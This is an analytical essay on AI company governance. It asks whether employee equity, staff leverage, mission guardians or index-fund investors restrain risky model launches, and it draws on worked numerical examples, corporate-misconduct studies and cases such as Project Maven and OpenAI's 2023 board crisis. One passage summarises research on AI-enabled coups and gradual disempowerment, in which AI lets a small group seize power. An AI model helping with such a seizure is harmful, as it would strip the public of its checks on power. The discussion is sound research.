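A made-up example shows how large the conflict between owners and outsiders can be. A company worth $500 billion has a powerful new model ready. It can wait, or launch now and accept a small chance of a disaster that destroys the company and does $10 trillion of harm to other people.

| Choice and outcome | Chance | Value of the company | Harm to outsiders |
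|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100% | $500 billion | None |
| Launch, goes well | 98% | $600 billion | None |
| Launch, disaster | 2% | Nothing | $10 trillion |
| Launch, average of both outcomes | | $588 billion | $200 billion |

Owners expect to gain $88 billion from launching, and outsiders expect to lose $200 billion. The owners can ignore most of the harm because the law limits their loss to what they have invested. If they care only about the average return, they will favour launching until the chance of disaster reaches one in six. At that point outsiders would expect to lose about $1.7 trillion.

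Employees might be more careful than other owners, because they live in the world that the disaster would damage. Suppose an employee would die in it and values their life at $10 million, roughly in line with the figures American regulators use. A 2 percent risk of death then costs $200,000. The employee's stake rises by a fifth if the launch goes well and becomes worthless if it does not, an average gain of 17.6 percent. On these figures, an employee with a stake above about $1.14 million ($200,000 divided by 0.176) does better by favouring the launch. OpenAI's 2024 share sale, split equally, would have paid each employee slightly more than $1.14 million.

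Concern for others can reverse this result. Under Hart and Zingales's rule, a shareholder who feels responsible compares the $88 billion gain with $200 billion multiplied by the weight he or she puts on harm to others. Anyone with a weight above 0.44 would vote to wait. The equity argument therefore holds if employees care about strangers less than 44% as much as they care about themselves, or if they feel that the decision is not theirs. They do not have to be callous.

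Companies usually delay a launch to make it safer, but the example assumes that waiting changes nothing, which could mislead. Suppose more testing would cut the chance of disaster from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. The launch would then be worth $597 billion to the owners on average, so they would give up as much as $9 billion for the delay. Outsiders would gain $150 billion from it. Equity does give people a reason to be careful, but in this case it is only 6 percent as strong as the reason outsiders have.

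The example also leaves out rivals and benefits. If a competitor is about to launch an equally dangerous model, waiting protects outsiders much less, and the company that waits may not keep its $500 billion value. Hart and Zingales raise this problem but leave it open, noting that a clean company may lose its whole market to a rival that does more damage than it would have done. Outsiders may also gain from a good model, for instance through better medicine. If a successful launch brought them about $204 billion in benefits, they would break even on average.

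The employee's threshold is the least reliable figure. Regulators base their value of a life on what people accept for very small risks, and few people would take a one-in-fifty chance of dying for $200,000. If the employee wanted five times as much to accept that risk, the threshold would rise to $5.7 million. The threshold depends even more on how dangerous the employee thinks the launch is. An employee who put the chance of disaster at 0.2 percent would favour launching with a stake of only about $100,000. Two colleagues with equal holdings can therefore disagree about whether to launch, and an outsider who sees a rich employee support a launch cannot tell whether money or optimism is the reason. The money may also have encouraged the optimism.

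### What equity does to conduct in other industries

The example shows what people would do if they followed their financial interest. The best evidence on whether they do comes from outside AI.

In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) asked whether companies that misstate their accounts use stock options to keep ordinary staff quiet. An option lets its holder buy shares later at a fixed price, so it gains value as the share price rises. Because misstated accounts usually inflate that price, an employee with options loses money when the truth comes out. The researchers studied shareholder class actions from 1996 to 2011 that alleged misreporting. According to Columbia Business School (2016), the sample contained 784 cases at 663 companies, which the researchers compared with other large American companies that had no alleged violation.

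During the misreporting, these companies granted ordinary employees options on an average of 2.49 percent of their shares, compared with 2.17 percent beforehand and 1.67 percent afterwards. The comparison companies granted 1.62 percent. Among the companies accused of misreporting, those where no employee blew the whistle had granted 2.44 percent, compared with 1.37 percent where an employee did. Employees' accumulated holdings were also larger where staff stayed silent, at options on 6.14 percent of the shares, compared with 3.47 percent where someone spoke up (Posner, 2016).

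These differences are large, but they do not prove that options kept employees from reporting misconduct. On these averages, nearly two-thirds of the gap between the misreporting companies and the others existed before the misreporting began, so the two groups probably differed in other ways. A company that shares little of its success with its staff may also have angrier staff, who would be quicker to report it. Call and colleagues described their own evidence as "circumstantial". A published response, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, agreed and added that the evidence was "puzzling in several respects".

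The period also matters because, since August 2011, a whistleblower in the United States has been able to collect 10 to 30 percent of the penalties in a securities case, so someone who gives up valuable options may now get something in return. An AI engineer who reports a badly tested model can't collect such an award unless the company also misled its investors.

Studies of chief executives link equity more firmly to risk. *CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct* (Chircop, Tarsalewska and Trzeciakiewicz, 2025) examined 1,916 American companies between 2000 and 2018. It measured how much each chief executive's wealth would rise if the share price became more volatile. Options have this effect because the holder profits from big gains but does not bear big losses. A one standard deviation increase in this measure was associated with 6.7 percent more violations of workplace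 law and 5.5 percent higher penalties. Lower spending on safety and heavier workloads explained part of the effect. The study also looked at a 2005 accounting change that made options less attractive to companies. Executives received fewer options afterwards, and violations fell.

Product safety shows a similar pattern. *Throwing caution to the wind* (Gilroy, 2015) describes research on 386 chief executives of companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration. Those who received more of their pay in stock options over two years were more likely to have a product recall the following year. The effect was weaker for executives who had been in the job longer, and nearly absent among founders.

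Other research on ordinary employees finds the opposite. In *Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety*, Chen, Ofosu and colleagues (2025) report that options for ordinary staff lead to fewer injuries. They attribute this to staff with options staying longer and cooperating more, and they rule out that staff were simply reporting fewer dangers. They relied on the same accounting change as Chircop and colleagues. If that change reduced options for both executives and staff at the same companies, the effects of the two reductions are hard to separate, which makes both results somewhat less certain.

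Staff shareholders also seem to watch one another. *Inside the Firm* (Karimi, 2025) found fewer data breaches at companies where a larger share of employee ownership plan participants were active, although the effect was weaker in large companies. *Keeping them honest?* (Birkhead, 2024) found that managers at S&P 1500 companies from 2008 to 2019 manipulated earnings less where most employees owned stock. This result is in tension with the finding that options keep people quiet about false accounts.

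Differences in who bears the financial costs of harm help explain these findings. Injuries and data breaches cost the company money, so employees who own shares have a financial reason to prevent them. False accounts raise the share price until somebody exposes them, so the same employees have a reason to stay quiet. AI launches carry some of both kinds of risk. Equity should make staff careful about faults that would embarrass the company within months, but much less careful about harm that falls on people outside the company or appears only after staff have sold their shares.

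Birkhead's explanation suggests that the size of a stake also matters. The typical employee in earlier research held about $27,000 of stock, while managers held roughly $2.2 million, and Birkhead reasons that small holdings leave staff with little to gain from inflated earnings. Many participants also cannot sell until they retire or leave. Researchers at a leading AI company may hold stakes closer to those of the managers, and some have been able to sell in tender offers. The reassuring studies of ordinary employees are therefore a poor guide to these researchers' behavior, and the studies of executives may be a better one.

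This argument has two complications. First, *Rank and file equity compensation and earnings management* points out that ordinary employees may not believe they can affect the share price, in which case equity would not change their conduct. That is plausible for a cashier at a large retailer, but less so for a researcher whose departure would make the news. Second, staff shareholders do not always act like investors, and equity may tie them to their managers as much as to the share price. Karimi's review of earlier work describes managers who use employee ownership to win allies against a takeover, and employee votes that let managers make acquisitions that destroy value.

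### Paying people to be careful

If pay causes the problem, a company might fix it by changing how it pays people. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers performance share units, which give the holder more or fewer shares, usually after three years, depending on whether the company met its targets. An AI company could make safety one of those targets.

Some evidence suggests that tying pay to safety works for ordinary hazards. *Workplace Safety Incentives, Board Risk Oversight, and Employee Safety*, a conference paper, reports fewer injuries where managers' pay depended on workplace safety. But injuries are easy to count, and AI companies have no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is, so whoever does the measuring would control a large part of everyone's pay. The chapter suggests giving that job to an outside referee modelled on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, because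 the board might itself have drifted toward growth.

Timing is harder to fix. A researcher whose work contributes to a disaster in fifteen years will have collected the shares long before then. Making researchers wait that long for their shares would drive them to other employers. This objection is much weaker if the serious dangers are only a few years away.

In the launch example, taking back shares after a disaster would also have little effect, because the shares would already be worthless. To change anyone's mind, the scheme has to reward precautions before the launch, such as finishing a set of tests. An employee with a $5 million stake expects to be $680,000 better off from launching, even after allowing for the risk of death, so a safety bonus smaller than that would not change the employee's financial preference.

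Two kinds of debt would put the penalty on the whole company. The company must repay a corporate social responsibility bond only if it misses its social goals. Flexible low-yield (FLY) paper is low-interest debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which shrinks the other shareholders' stakes. Both would also raise cash to pay staff, so the company could hand out less equity.

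Stopping the launch in the example would require the company to owe about $90 billion in social responsibility bonds, or to have issued FLY paper that converts into about 15 percent of its shares. Buyers of the bonds would lose their money whenever the company behaved well, so they would effectively be donors. According to the chapter, there would be too few such buyers, partly because private companies cannot sell to the general public. Anthropic now can, but the buyers in its listing hoped to make money, and it is hard to imagine raising $90 billion from people who expect to lose it. Someone would also have to decide whether the company had broken its promise, which raises the referee problem again.

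Even a well-designed scheme would bind only the company that adopted it. Staff who doubt the warnings about AI could move to a rival that pays more and asks for less. The chapter therefore advises citizens who take the dangers seriously not to rely on private arrangements to address them. Tallarita similarly concluded that making safety profitable is the best hope for private governance, but that governments will have to step in.

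### Staff who joined because of the danger

Many people work at AI companies because they worry about AI, so their shareholdings may be a crude predictor of their conduct. Some evidence supports this. In the product recall study, options had almost no effect on founders, which the researchers attributed to their wish to protect what they had built. ProMarket cites a survey of about 42,000 US federal employees in which moral concerns mattered more than personal benefit in decisions to report wrongdoing.

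Neither finding is conclusive. A founder who wants to protect the company may not be trying to protect outsiders. Federal employees own no shares in their agencies, so the survey cannot show how many of them would have kept quiet if they had several million dollars at stake.

People who worry about AI may also support a launch. If they believe that their employer is more careful than its rivals, they have a sincere reason to want it ahead, and they can easily think that the rivals would cause the harm anyway. They can also profit from the launch, so their pay gives them no reason to check whether their employer is as careful as they believe.

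## The case that needing its staff keeps an AI company in check

An AI company's employees, not its executives, train the models, run the tests and write the code that delivers a release to customers, so a chief executive who wants something reckless done needs enough people willing to do it. People who find this reassuring accept that staff own shares and may like growth, but they think a company can do only what its researchers will tolerate, however rich those researchers become.

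Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told a journalist in 2019 that AI researchers should "vote with their feet" and avoid companies whose results they disagreed with. He said researchers were scarce, so each of them had a lot of power. Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) opens with this remark and then examines how researchers used that power between 2013 and 2019. *Researchers United?*, a more recent Brookings commentary, likewise advises anyone who cares about the future of AI to pay more attention to the people who build it and less to their chief executives.

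### Why a reckless order needs willing staff

Employees usually learn of a danger first. Whoever runs a test sees the result the same day, while directors may have to wait for an executive to tell them. In 2023 OpenAI's board depended on two senior employees for much of its evidence against Sam Altman. Outsiders find it even harder to learn of dangers, partly because technology companies widely use non-disclosure agreements, which Belfield notes can silence people even after they leave.

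Knowing about a danger gives employees little power unless the company also needs them. Belfield uses a definition from labour economics, in which bargaining power is the ability to impose costs on the other side for failing to agree, while avoiding or absorbing one's own. By that definition, AI researchers had strong bargaining power in 2020. Their employers could not replace them quickly or operate with a skeleton crew. Online products need constant maintenance, so managers could not stockpile them and wait out a dispute, as a car maker might. Estimates of the number of qualified people ranged from 22,400 to 300,000, but pay suggested a shortage on any estimate, since specialists with little or no experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock. Apart from non-disclosure agreements, the main weakness Belfield found was that few researchers belonged to a union.

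The third part of the argument is that an order is more likely to meet a refusal when it needs more people. Suppose an order needs twenty specialists, and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If the order needs only three people, the chance falls to about 14 percent.

An executive may never order a project if they expect some employees to refuse and possibly warn colleagues, directors or a newspaper. A manager can replace anyone who refuses, and in a company of a thousand where 950 would agree, finding twenty willing people is easy. But the manager cannot tell in advance who will refuse, and anyone who does will already know about the plan.

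If fear of staff objections stops people from proposing some projects, most of the check's effect is hard to see. People can easily underestimate that effect, or claim it without evidence, since executives may simply not have wanted those projects. The best evidence comes from cases where managers went ahead and staff objected.

### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. Google's part in it became public in March 2018. In April, 3,000 employees signed an open letter against it. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published AI Principles that included a pledge not to build weapons. In October, it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon contract for cloud computing.

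The evidence that staff caused the Maven decision is good, because Google reversed course within about two months of the letter. The evidence is weaker for JEDI, since a company that doubts it will win a contract has other reasons to withdraw. The signers' motives are also clearer than those of OpenAI's staff in 2023, whose demand would save the value of their own equity. Google's employees were asking their company to turn down business, and as shareholders they stood to lose from that, though only a tiny amount given Google's size.

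It is harder to say whether the public became any safer, because the Pentagon carried on with Maven using other contractors. Belfield claims only that the protests paused relations between the American military and technology companies, and perhaps complicated them permanently.

Other campaigns in 2018 had mixed results. Fifty researchers promised to boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, over a research centre it ran with an arms company, and KAIST soon said it would not work on autonomous weapons. In November, 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out for a day over sexual harassment, which helped end the company's requirement that full-time staff take complaints to private arbitration. But open letters at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce against work for American immigration agencies had no clear success. Belfield chose these cases to illustrate the range of activism, so they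 cannot show how often it works.

In an appendix, Belfield describes AI researchers as a "veto player", a political science term for someone who must agree before a change can happen. Few American AI organisations were doing weapons research for the government at the time. To change that, the government, the companies' managers and their staff all had to agree, and many staff did not. Belfield suspects that officials and managers had thought they needed only each other's consent.

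The idea of a veto explains why Google's staff could stop something new, but a veto may be less useful for slowing work already under way. At a company that releases a stronger model every few months, employees who want a pause are asking for a change, and managers can veto it.

### Google's return to military work

In February 2025 Google removed the pledge about weapons from its AI Principles. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements on using AI in classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Google's contract lets the military use its models for any lawful government purpose, but not for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* by 王 (2026), a Chinese summary of BBC reporting. Alex Turner's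 *Why I Left Google DeepMind* recounts how some staff fought the deal from inside and failed.

The staff veto on military work therefore lasted for some years and then ended. Belfield had thought it might weaken because universities were training more AI specialists, which would make each one easier to replace unless demand grew as fast. Belfield also thought a larger workforce might agree on less, because its members would not have spent years at the same small conferences, and that the Pentagon might grow closer to Silicon Valley through its work on ethical principles for AI.

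The technology has also changed in a way that probably weakens objectors. Building a specialised system for reading drone footage requires engineers who know what they are building and can refuse. But a hospital, a bank and an army can all use the same general-purpose model, so a researcher who improves it helps all of them, and the army needs only a small team to install it. Refusing to work on one use then achieves little, and the remaining option is to refuse to work on the model at all, which is a much greater sacrifice for the employee.

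The Pentagon has agreements with eight companies, so a revolt at one would still leave it with seven others. This kind of resistance is also tiring. Two of the Google employees who circulated a letter in 2018 against Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, wrote that opposing one bad project after another amounted to "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

### Institutions that serve people because they need them

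The argument that needing people keeps an institution in check is much older than AI, and its best-known form concerns governments. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states and economies serve ordinary people as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing where to work. The paper puts more weight on the fact that these institutions cannot function without human labour and cooperation. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police and the army. A state that needs educated workers builds schools, and one that needs a willing army drawn from the population has a reason to extend political rights.

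For example, a government that depends on soldiers cannot mistreat them, or the part of the population they come from, beyond a certain point, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and whole units can also refuse an order. The paper warns that both limits may weaken as AI takes over security work.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply similar reasoning to seizures of power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A coup has always needed many people to cooperate, and some of them could refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a very small group could attempt a coup, and that group might be the leaders of an AI company.

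Neither work is mainly about how an AI company treats its present staff, so the comparison needs some care. It is most convincing for harms that would also fall on the staff. If an executive asked engineers to help seize a government, the engineers would have to live under the result, and no plausible share price would make up for that. The comparison is less convincing for a model released two months too early, because nearly all the expected harm falls on people outside the company.

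The state that Kulveit and colleagues describe also has to look after almost everybody, because it needs them as taxpayers, workers or soldiers, whereas an AI company needs only a few thousand people. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns about institutions that depend on relatively few people, such as a state that lives on oil revenue. That state depends less on its citizens, and it can use the money to keep the loyalty of the groups it does need, like the army and the social elite. Those groups have plenty of leverage, but the public gets little from it.

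### Whom a leader has to please

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), generalizes that warning. They assume that leaders want above all to stay in power. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) restates the model, which divides a country into nested groups. The residents are everyone who lives there. The selectorate is the residents who might influence the choice of leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs.

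A leader can reward the coalition with private goods, such as cash or good jobs, that go only to its members. The leader can also provide public goods, such as clean water or peace, that benefit everyone, including people the leader doesn't need to please. The University of Chicago lecture slides *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023) give a simple version of this choice.

Suppose a leader has 100 units to spend. The leader can buy one public good worth 1 unit to every resident, or divide the units equally among the coalition's W members, giving each 100/W.

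| Members of the coalition (W) | Private reward for each | Public good, value to each | What the coalition prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | Private reward |
| 50 | 2 | 1 | Private reward |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | Either |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 | Public good |

Private rewards are the better choice for the leader whenever W is below 100, however many residents the country has. In a country of a million people, the public good would create a million units of benefit at a cost of 100, but a leader who needs only ten supporters would still do better by paying them.

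The leader may not even have to pay them much. In the slides, a challenger cannot say in advance who will belong to the new coalition. If the selectorate has 1,000 members and the coalition ten, each supporter has a 1 percent chance of a place in the challenger's coalition. A 1 percent chance of 10 units is worth 0.1 units, so the challenger's best offer is the public good, worth 1 unit. The leader can beat that by giving each of the ten supporters slightly more than 1 unit, which costs a little over 10 units and leaves almost 90 for the leader.

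Applied to an AI company, the theory implies that executives would serve the staff because they need them. Outsiders would benefit only if the easiest way to please employees also happened to protect everyone else.

### How well AI staff fit the model

Nobody appears to have applied selectorate theory to AI developers in print. *The Veto Variable* (2026) comes closest, but it uses the theory as a comparison for an AI agent's relations with the people who can override it. The argument below is therefore an untested extension of the theory.

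Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2011), two of the theory's founders, apply it to business in *Dictator's Handbook V*, where they compare large listed companies to autocracies with rigged elections. Millions of shareholders have a nominal vote, but a chief executive survives by pleasing senior executives, directors and perhaps a few large investors. That list leaves out ordinary employees, but they clearly belonged on it at OpenAI in 2023. The coalition whose support the chief executive needed therefore numbered in the hundreds, which is very large by corporate standards.

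In the table above, a coalition of 770 would prefer the public good. But the threshold of 100 comes from dividing a made-up price for that good by its made-up value to each person. For an AI company, the equivalent of that price is whatever the company gives up by being careful, which can be enormous.

In the previous chapter's launch example, waiting cost the owners $88 billion on average and spared each employee a risk worth about $200,000. If all the money went to the coalition, it would need 440,000 members before waiting served them better than launching. If the staff owned a tenth of the company and so received a tenth of the gain, it would need 44,000. A staff of 3,000 is much larger than a board of directors but still far too small to meet that threshold. Each employee would gain about $2.9 million from the launch and lose about $200,000 in safety.

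Even self-interested employees can be expected to push a company to take cheap precautions, though not to stop a profitable launch. If more testing cut the chance of disaster from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, it would be worth $150,000 to each employee in personal safety, or $450 million to all 3,000. A chief executive who needs those employees has a reason to spend up to that much on top of what the company would spend to protect the value of its shares.

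Equity also makes it harder to separate private goods from public ones. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2004), in *The Political Economy of Corporate Fraud*, count dividends and a rising share price as a company's public goods, because every shareholder benefits in proportion to their holding. Under this version of the theory, a chief executive who comes to depend on thousands of employee shareholders instead of ten colleagues should spend less on perks for insiders and more on growth. That would benefit shareholders but not the people whom an unsafe model might harm.

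They also found that managers who depended on large coalitions were more likely to misreport results, based on a comparison of 372 randomly chosen American companies with 91 accused of accounting fraud between 1989 and 2001. Their explanation is that such managers are easier to remove when performance is poor, so they have more reason to hide it. A chief executive who needs thousands of employees might be tempted to hide a bad safety test or a lost contract, although staff who run the tests are harder to deceive than shareholders.

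The model explains the loyalty of AI staff less well. It assumes that supporters stick with a leader because they would probably lose their place under a new one. Jessica Weeks objected in *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014) that the senior people around a dictator often have power of their own and would keep it under a new leader. This applies even more clearly to AI researchers, because any new chief executive would need them. The model correctly implies that such people will be expensive, but it also implies that they will desert their leader easily, which OpenAI's staff did not do in 2023.

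Whether the theory works for countries is also in doubt. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, rechecked the statistics in the 2003 book. Countries with large coalitions are mostly democracies, so the analysis had to separate the effect of coalition size from the effect of democracy, but the book's method credited everything the two had in common to coalition size. When Clarke and Stone corrected this, 33 of the 70 results lost statistical significance or reversed direction. The book had estimated that people live nearly 13.5 years longer under the largest coalitions than under the smallest, more than four times the corrected estimate. The arithmetic in the table is still valid, but there is little evidence that coalition size shapes what leaders do as strongly as the book claimed.

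### Staff who care about more than their reward

The model's biggest gap when applied to AI companies is its assumption that supporters want only what they personally receive. Employees are also members of the public, with children and friends outside the company, and some hold strong moral views about their work. Belfield cites a small survey of British technology workers in which 16 percent of those in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of technology workers overall. The survey is too small to be strong evidence, and people can easily give a noble reason for changing jobs. Still, Google's staff had nothing obvious to gain personally from opposing the company's work for the Pentagon in 2018.

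More recent evidence comes from political donations. According to Mission Local, five Anthropic employees gave a combined $2.2 million to Public First, a committee that backs candidates who favour guardrails on AI. The committee mainly supported Alex Bores, who had championed a state law on safety and reporting for companies like Anthropic. People who cared only about their shares would be unlikely to spend an average of $440,000 to get their own employer regulated, unless they expected the rules to hurt its rivals more. But five donors may not be typical of their colleagues, and a donation puts no pressure on an employer.

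In the launch example, such views would have to be strong, because an employee who opposed the launch would be giving up about $2.7 million to protect strangers. Some people would do that, and they would not need to be a majority if the company could not do without them. A handful of specialists who alone understand a model's weaknesses could hold up a launch that thousands of their colleagues want, which even a majority of employees could not do if they were easy to replace.

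Managers can avoid depending on employees who might refuse an order, for example by training a second team or hiring candidates who worry less. Objectors may also reduce that dependence themselves by leaving. If the 16 percent in Belfield's survey are typical, many of the employees most willing to refuse an order have already left the companies that would give it.

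## The case for giving investors the last word

If employees are an unreliable check on an AI company, its founders can give that role to people who own none of the company. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this with mission guardians, whom investors do not choose. Fried and Reiter argue that such guardians can be worse than useless, and that a company is safer when investors can dismiss them.

### Directors who answer to nobody

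Critics usually complain that mission guardians are too weak and will give way to founders, investors and staff who hold equity. Fried and Reiter accept that this may happen but think guardians may also do too much. They call guardians "agents without principals". Shareholders can vote out an ordinary director, whose pay often rises with the share price, but guardians face neither pressure. A company also cannot pay guardians for success, because nobody can measure how much an AI company has benefited humanity.

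Guardians exist partly to give up profit, so investors' losses do not prove that such an arrangement has failed. OpenAI told its investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Fried and Reiter therefore look for what they call double trouble, in which guardians both hurt investors and bring about the opposite of what they intended.

The paper identifies only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission sharply conflicts with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. The chocolate maker Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk also have controlling bodies with a mission. But the body that controls Hershey supports a school and the one that controls Novo Nordisk funds medical research, and both need the company's profits to do it.

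Hart and Zingales had earlier considered a founder who installs a like-minded board and lets it choose its own successors. They thought this worked well for charities, where most decisions are about which causes to support. In a business, competence matters more, and a board that nobody can remove may protect a bad manager for years.

### Ben & Jerry's

The consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. To win the deal, it agreed to an eleven-member board with nine independent directors who would choose their own successors. These directors looked after Ben & Jerry's social mission and the integrity of its brand, while Unilever chose the chief executive and controlled finances and operations. The two sides kept their disputes private for about twenty years. According to the board, its objections in 2008 saved a Vermont factory that the chief executive wanted to close.

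In July 2021 the independent directors decided to end sales in the Israeli-occupied territories. The company announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract when it expired at the end of 2022. Israeli law forbids sellers to refuse customers because of where they live, so Fried and Reiter believe the company could leave the territories only by leaving Israel altogether. Several American states sold their Unilever securities in response, and the licensee, Avi Zinger, sued.

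Unilever settled with Zinger in June 2022 by giving him the business in Israel and the territories, including the rights to the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. His license had been about to expire, but as the owner he could sell there indefinitely. The directors sued Unilever and won some concessions, including $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups, but they did not stop the sales.

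Unilever separated its ice cream business into a new company in 2025. The new owner introduced term limits that removed the board's chair and two other independent directors, and the rest resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. The former directors are challenging the changes in court. If they lose, independent directors like these will have proved easier to remove than expected.

The dispute's cost to Unilever is uncertain. Fried and Reiter report that its shares lost almost $10 billion within a short period around the announcement. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. But Unilever had published disappointing results that July, and one news report that Fried and Reiter cite attributed the fall to rising commodity prices. Another linked the chief executive's departure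 to a failed attempt to buy a business from the drug company GSK. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

### Their reading of OpenAI and Anthropic

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in November 2023. The directors nearly wiped out the company's investors, but Altman kept his job and most of the directors lost theirs. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among the more safety-minded researchers, later left and founded competitors. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors chosen by investors would have caused such a crisis. They are probably right, but such directors might also have tolerated a chief executive who misled them, as long as the company kept growing.

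The claim that the directors damaged their own mission is harder to establish. They failed to remove Altman permanently, whatever their reasons. But the law firm that investigated the dismissal attributed it to lost trust, not safety, and Fried and Reiter say only that OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe". Sutskever and Murati had both complained about Altman before the board acted, so they might have left even if it had done nothing. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) draw a more balanced lesson, that the crisis illustrated both the promise and the limits of nonprofit control.

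Fried and Reiter think a similar crisis could happen again at OpenAI. Under its 2025 charter, directors must consider only the mission when deciding matters of safety and security, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation can halt a release. Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the directors in a year with two-thirds of their votes, but the Foundation can then choose the replacements. Even so, Fried and Reiter do not expect trouble soon, partly because OpenAI's guardians know that engineers could take an abandoned project to another company. On this view, the staff's leverage restrains the guardians as well as the executives.

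They are more comfortable with Anthropic because a large enough majority of its stockholders can end the powers of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. They call this provision a kill switch and expect it to work mainly as a deterrent, since trustees who fear dismissal will back down before stockholders use it. They admit it also makes the trustees less able to protect the public. Nobody has used it yet. Fried told Gioino that other companies might copy the structure if it works for 10 or 15 years.

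Fried and Reiter assume that investors would be unlikely to dismiss the trustees when humanity was really in danger, but this depends on investors recognising the danger. Suppose the trustees' directors blocked the launch in the earlier example, which had a 2 percent chance of disaster and was worth $88 billion to the owners on average. Many investors would sincerely doubt the 2 percent figure and consider the directors unreasonable, which is when Fried and Reiter expect investors to use the provision.

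### How far two cases can go

By December 2026 the three companies had operated with guardians for a combined 32 years or so, counting Ben & Jerry's only up to 2021. Two crises in that time is one every 16 years. But with so few events, the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about one every four years to one every 130, even assuming the risk is constant and the same at all three companies. Fried and Reiter also have no comparison group. Companies whose investors choose the board have crises too, and some of these companies do great harm to the public without any boardroom crisis.

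Successes are harder to see than failures. If the Ben & Jerry's directors prevented other decisions like the factory closure during their twenty quiet years, hardly anyone outside the company would know.

The two crises also support more than one conclusion. Ben & Jerry's directors could announce that sales would end, but Unilever controlled the operations and could keep selling. OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive but could not keep the staff. In both companies the guardians had the formal power to start a fight but not the practical power to win it. A company could respond by giving guardians less power, as Fried and Reiter recommend, or more. If the independent directors had owned Ben & Jerry's trademarks, for example, Unilever could not have handed over the Israeli business.

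The cases support warning investors and founders that guardians are risky and that good intentions do not make them competent, but they do not show that the public would be safer if investors had the final say. Fried and Reiter write that they do not know whether OpenAI's fully protected guardians are good for society. Justifying investor control on safety grounds would also require some reason to think that investors want caution.

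### Investors who own a little of everything

One possible reason to give investors the last word is that many large investors own shares in almost every listed company. An index fund buys the whole market, so it cannot escape a disaster by choosing different companies. If an AI system brought down banks or power grids, the fund would lose far more on those holdings than it had gained on the AI developer. Coffee (2021), a law professor at Columbia University, expects investors of this kind to resist companies that impose costs on others. *The Future of Disclosure* puts it this way: "Owning the market, the 'universal' shareholder will protect the market".

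The launch example shows how strong this motive could be. Suppose a fund owns 1 percent of the AI company and 1 percent of every other company. The launch earns the fund $880 million on average. Outsiders lose $200 billion on average, and the fund bears 1 percent of any of those losses that fall on the other companies it owns. It should therefore oppose the launch if more than 44 percent of the losses fall on those companies. The threshold is the same as for a shareholder with a conscience, but the fund only has to care about its own returns.

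The result depends heavily on what the fund owns. If it held 2 percent of the AI company and 1 percent of everything else, 88 percent of the harm would have to fall on its other companies before it objected. Deaths and injuries also harm the people who suffer them far more than they reduce company profits. And if a successful launch made other companies more productive, the fund would have another reason to favour it.

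Tallarita (2021), in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, tested this argument on climate change and found it much weaker than its supporters claim. The 167 funds Tallarita examined, all holders of the oil company ExxonMobil, had a disproportionate share of their money in energy companies, rich countries and large firms. Index fund managers also compete on low fees, so they can spend little on pressing companies to change, and rival funds would share any benefit without paying for it.

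Tallarita's other main objection is that investors give too little weight to distant losses. Imagine a fund that owns 1 percent of the economy and could prevent a $1 trillion loss in 2150. At the 2 percent discount rate that many experts consider right for society, the fund's share of that loss is worth $777 million today. At the 7 percent rate that private investors use, it is worth only $1.6 million, so the fund would have little reason to act.

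This objection is much less serious if the danger from AI is near. To avoid the same loss five years from now, the fund would pay up to $9.1 billion at the lower rate and $7.1 billion at the higher one. The difference still matters, but it would not stop the fund from acting. With AI, the problem is more likely to be that fund managers do not believe the loss will happen.

Even a worried index fund may have no way to influence a company. Many of the world's largest companies are private, belong to a government, or have a dominant shareholder who can ignore the others. Index funds mostly buy listed shares, so they had little chance to influence Anthropic before November 2026, and its share structure still gives them little influence.

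### Shareholders who vote with their conscience

Investors may also want caution because they care about other people. In *The New Corporate Governance*, Hart and Zingales point to a sharp rise in shareholder campaigns on environmental and social issues, some of which may lower the value of the companies. They argue that shareholders want more from a company than money, so its managers should serve shareholders' welfare and not only the share price.

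Voting suits such shareholders better than selling. It gives the majority the policy it prefers, which avoids the amoral drift that a takeover can cause. Selling shares in protest may even backfire by leaving the company to the people who care least about the damage.

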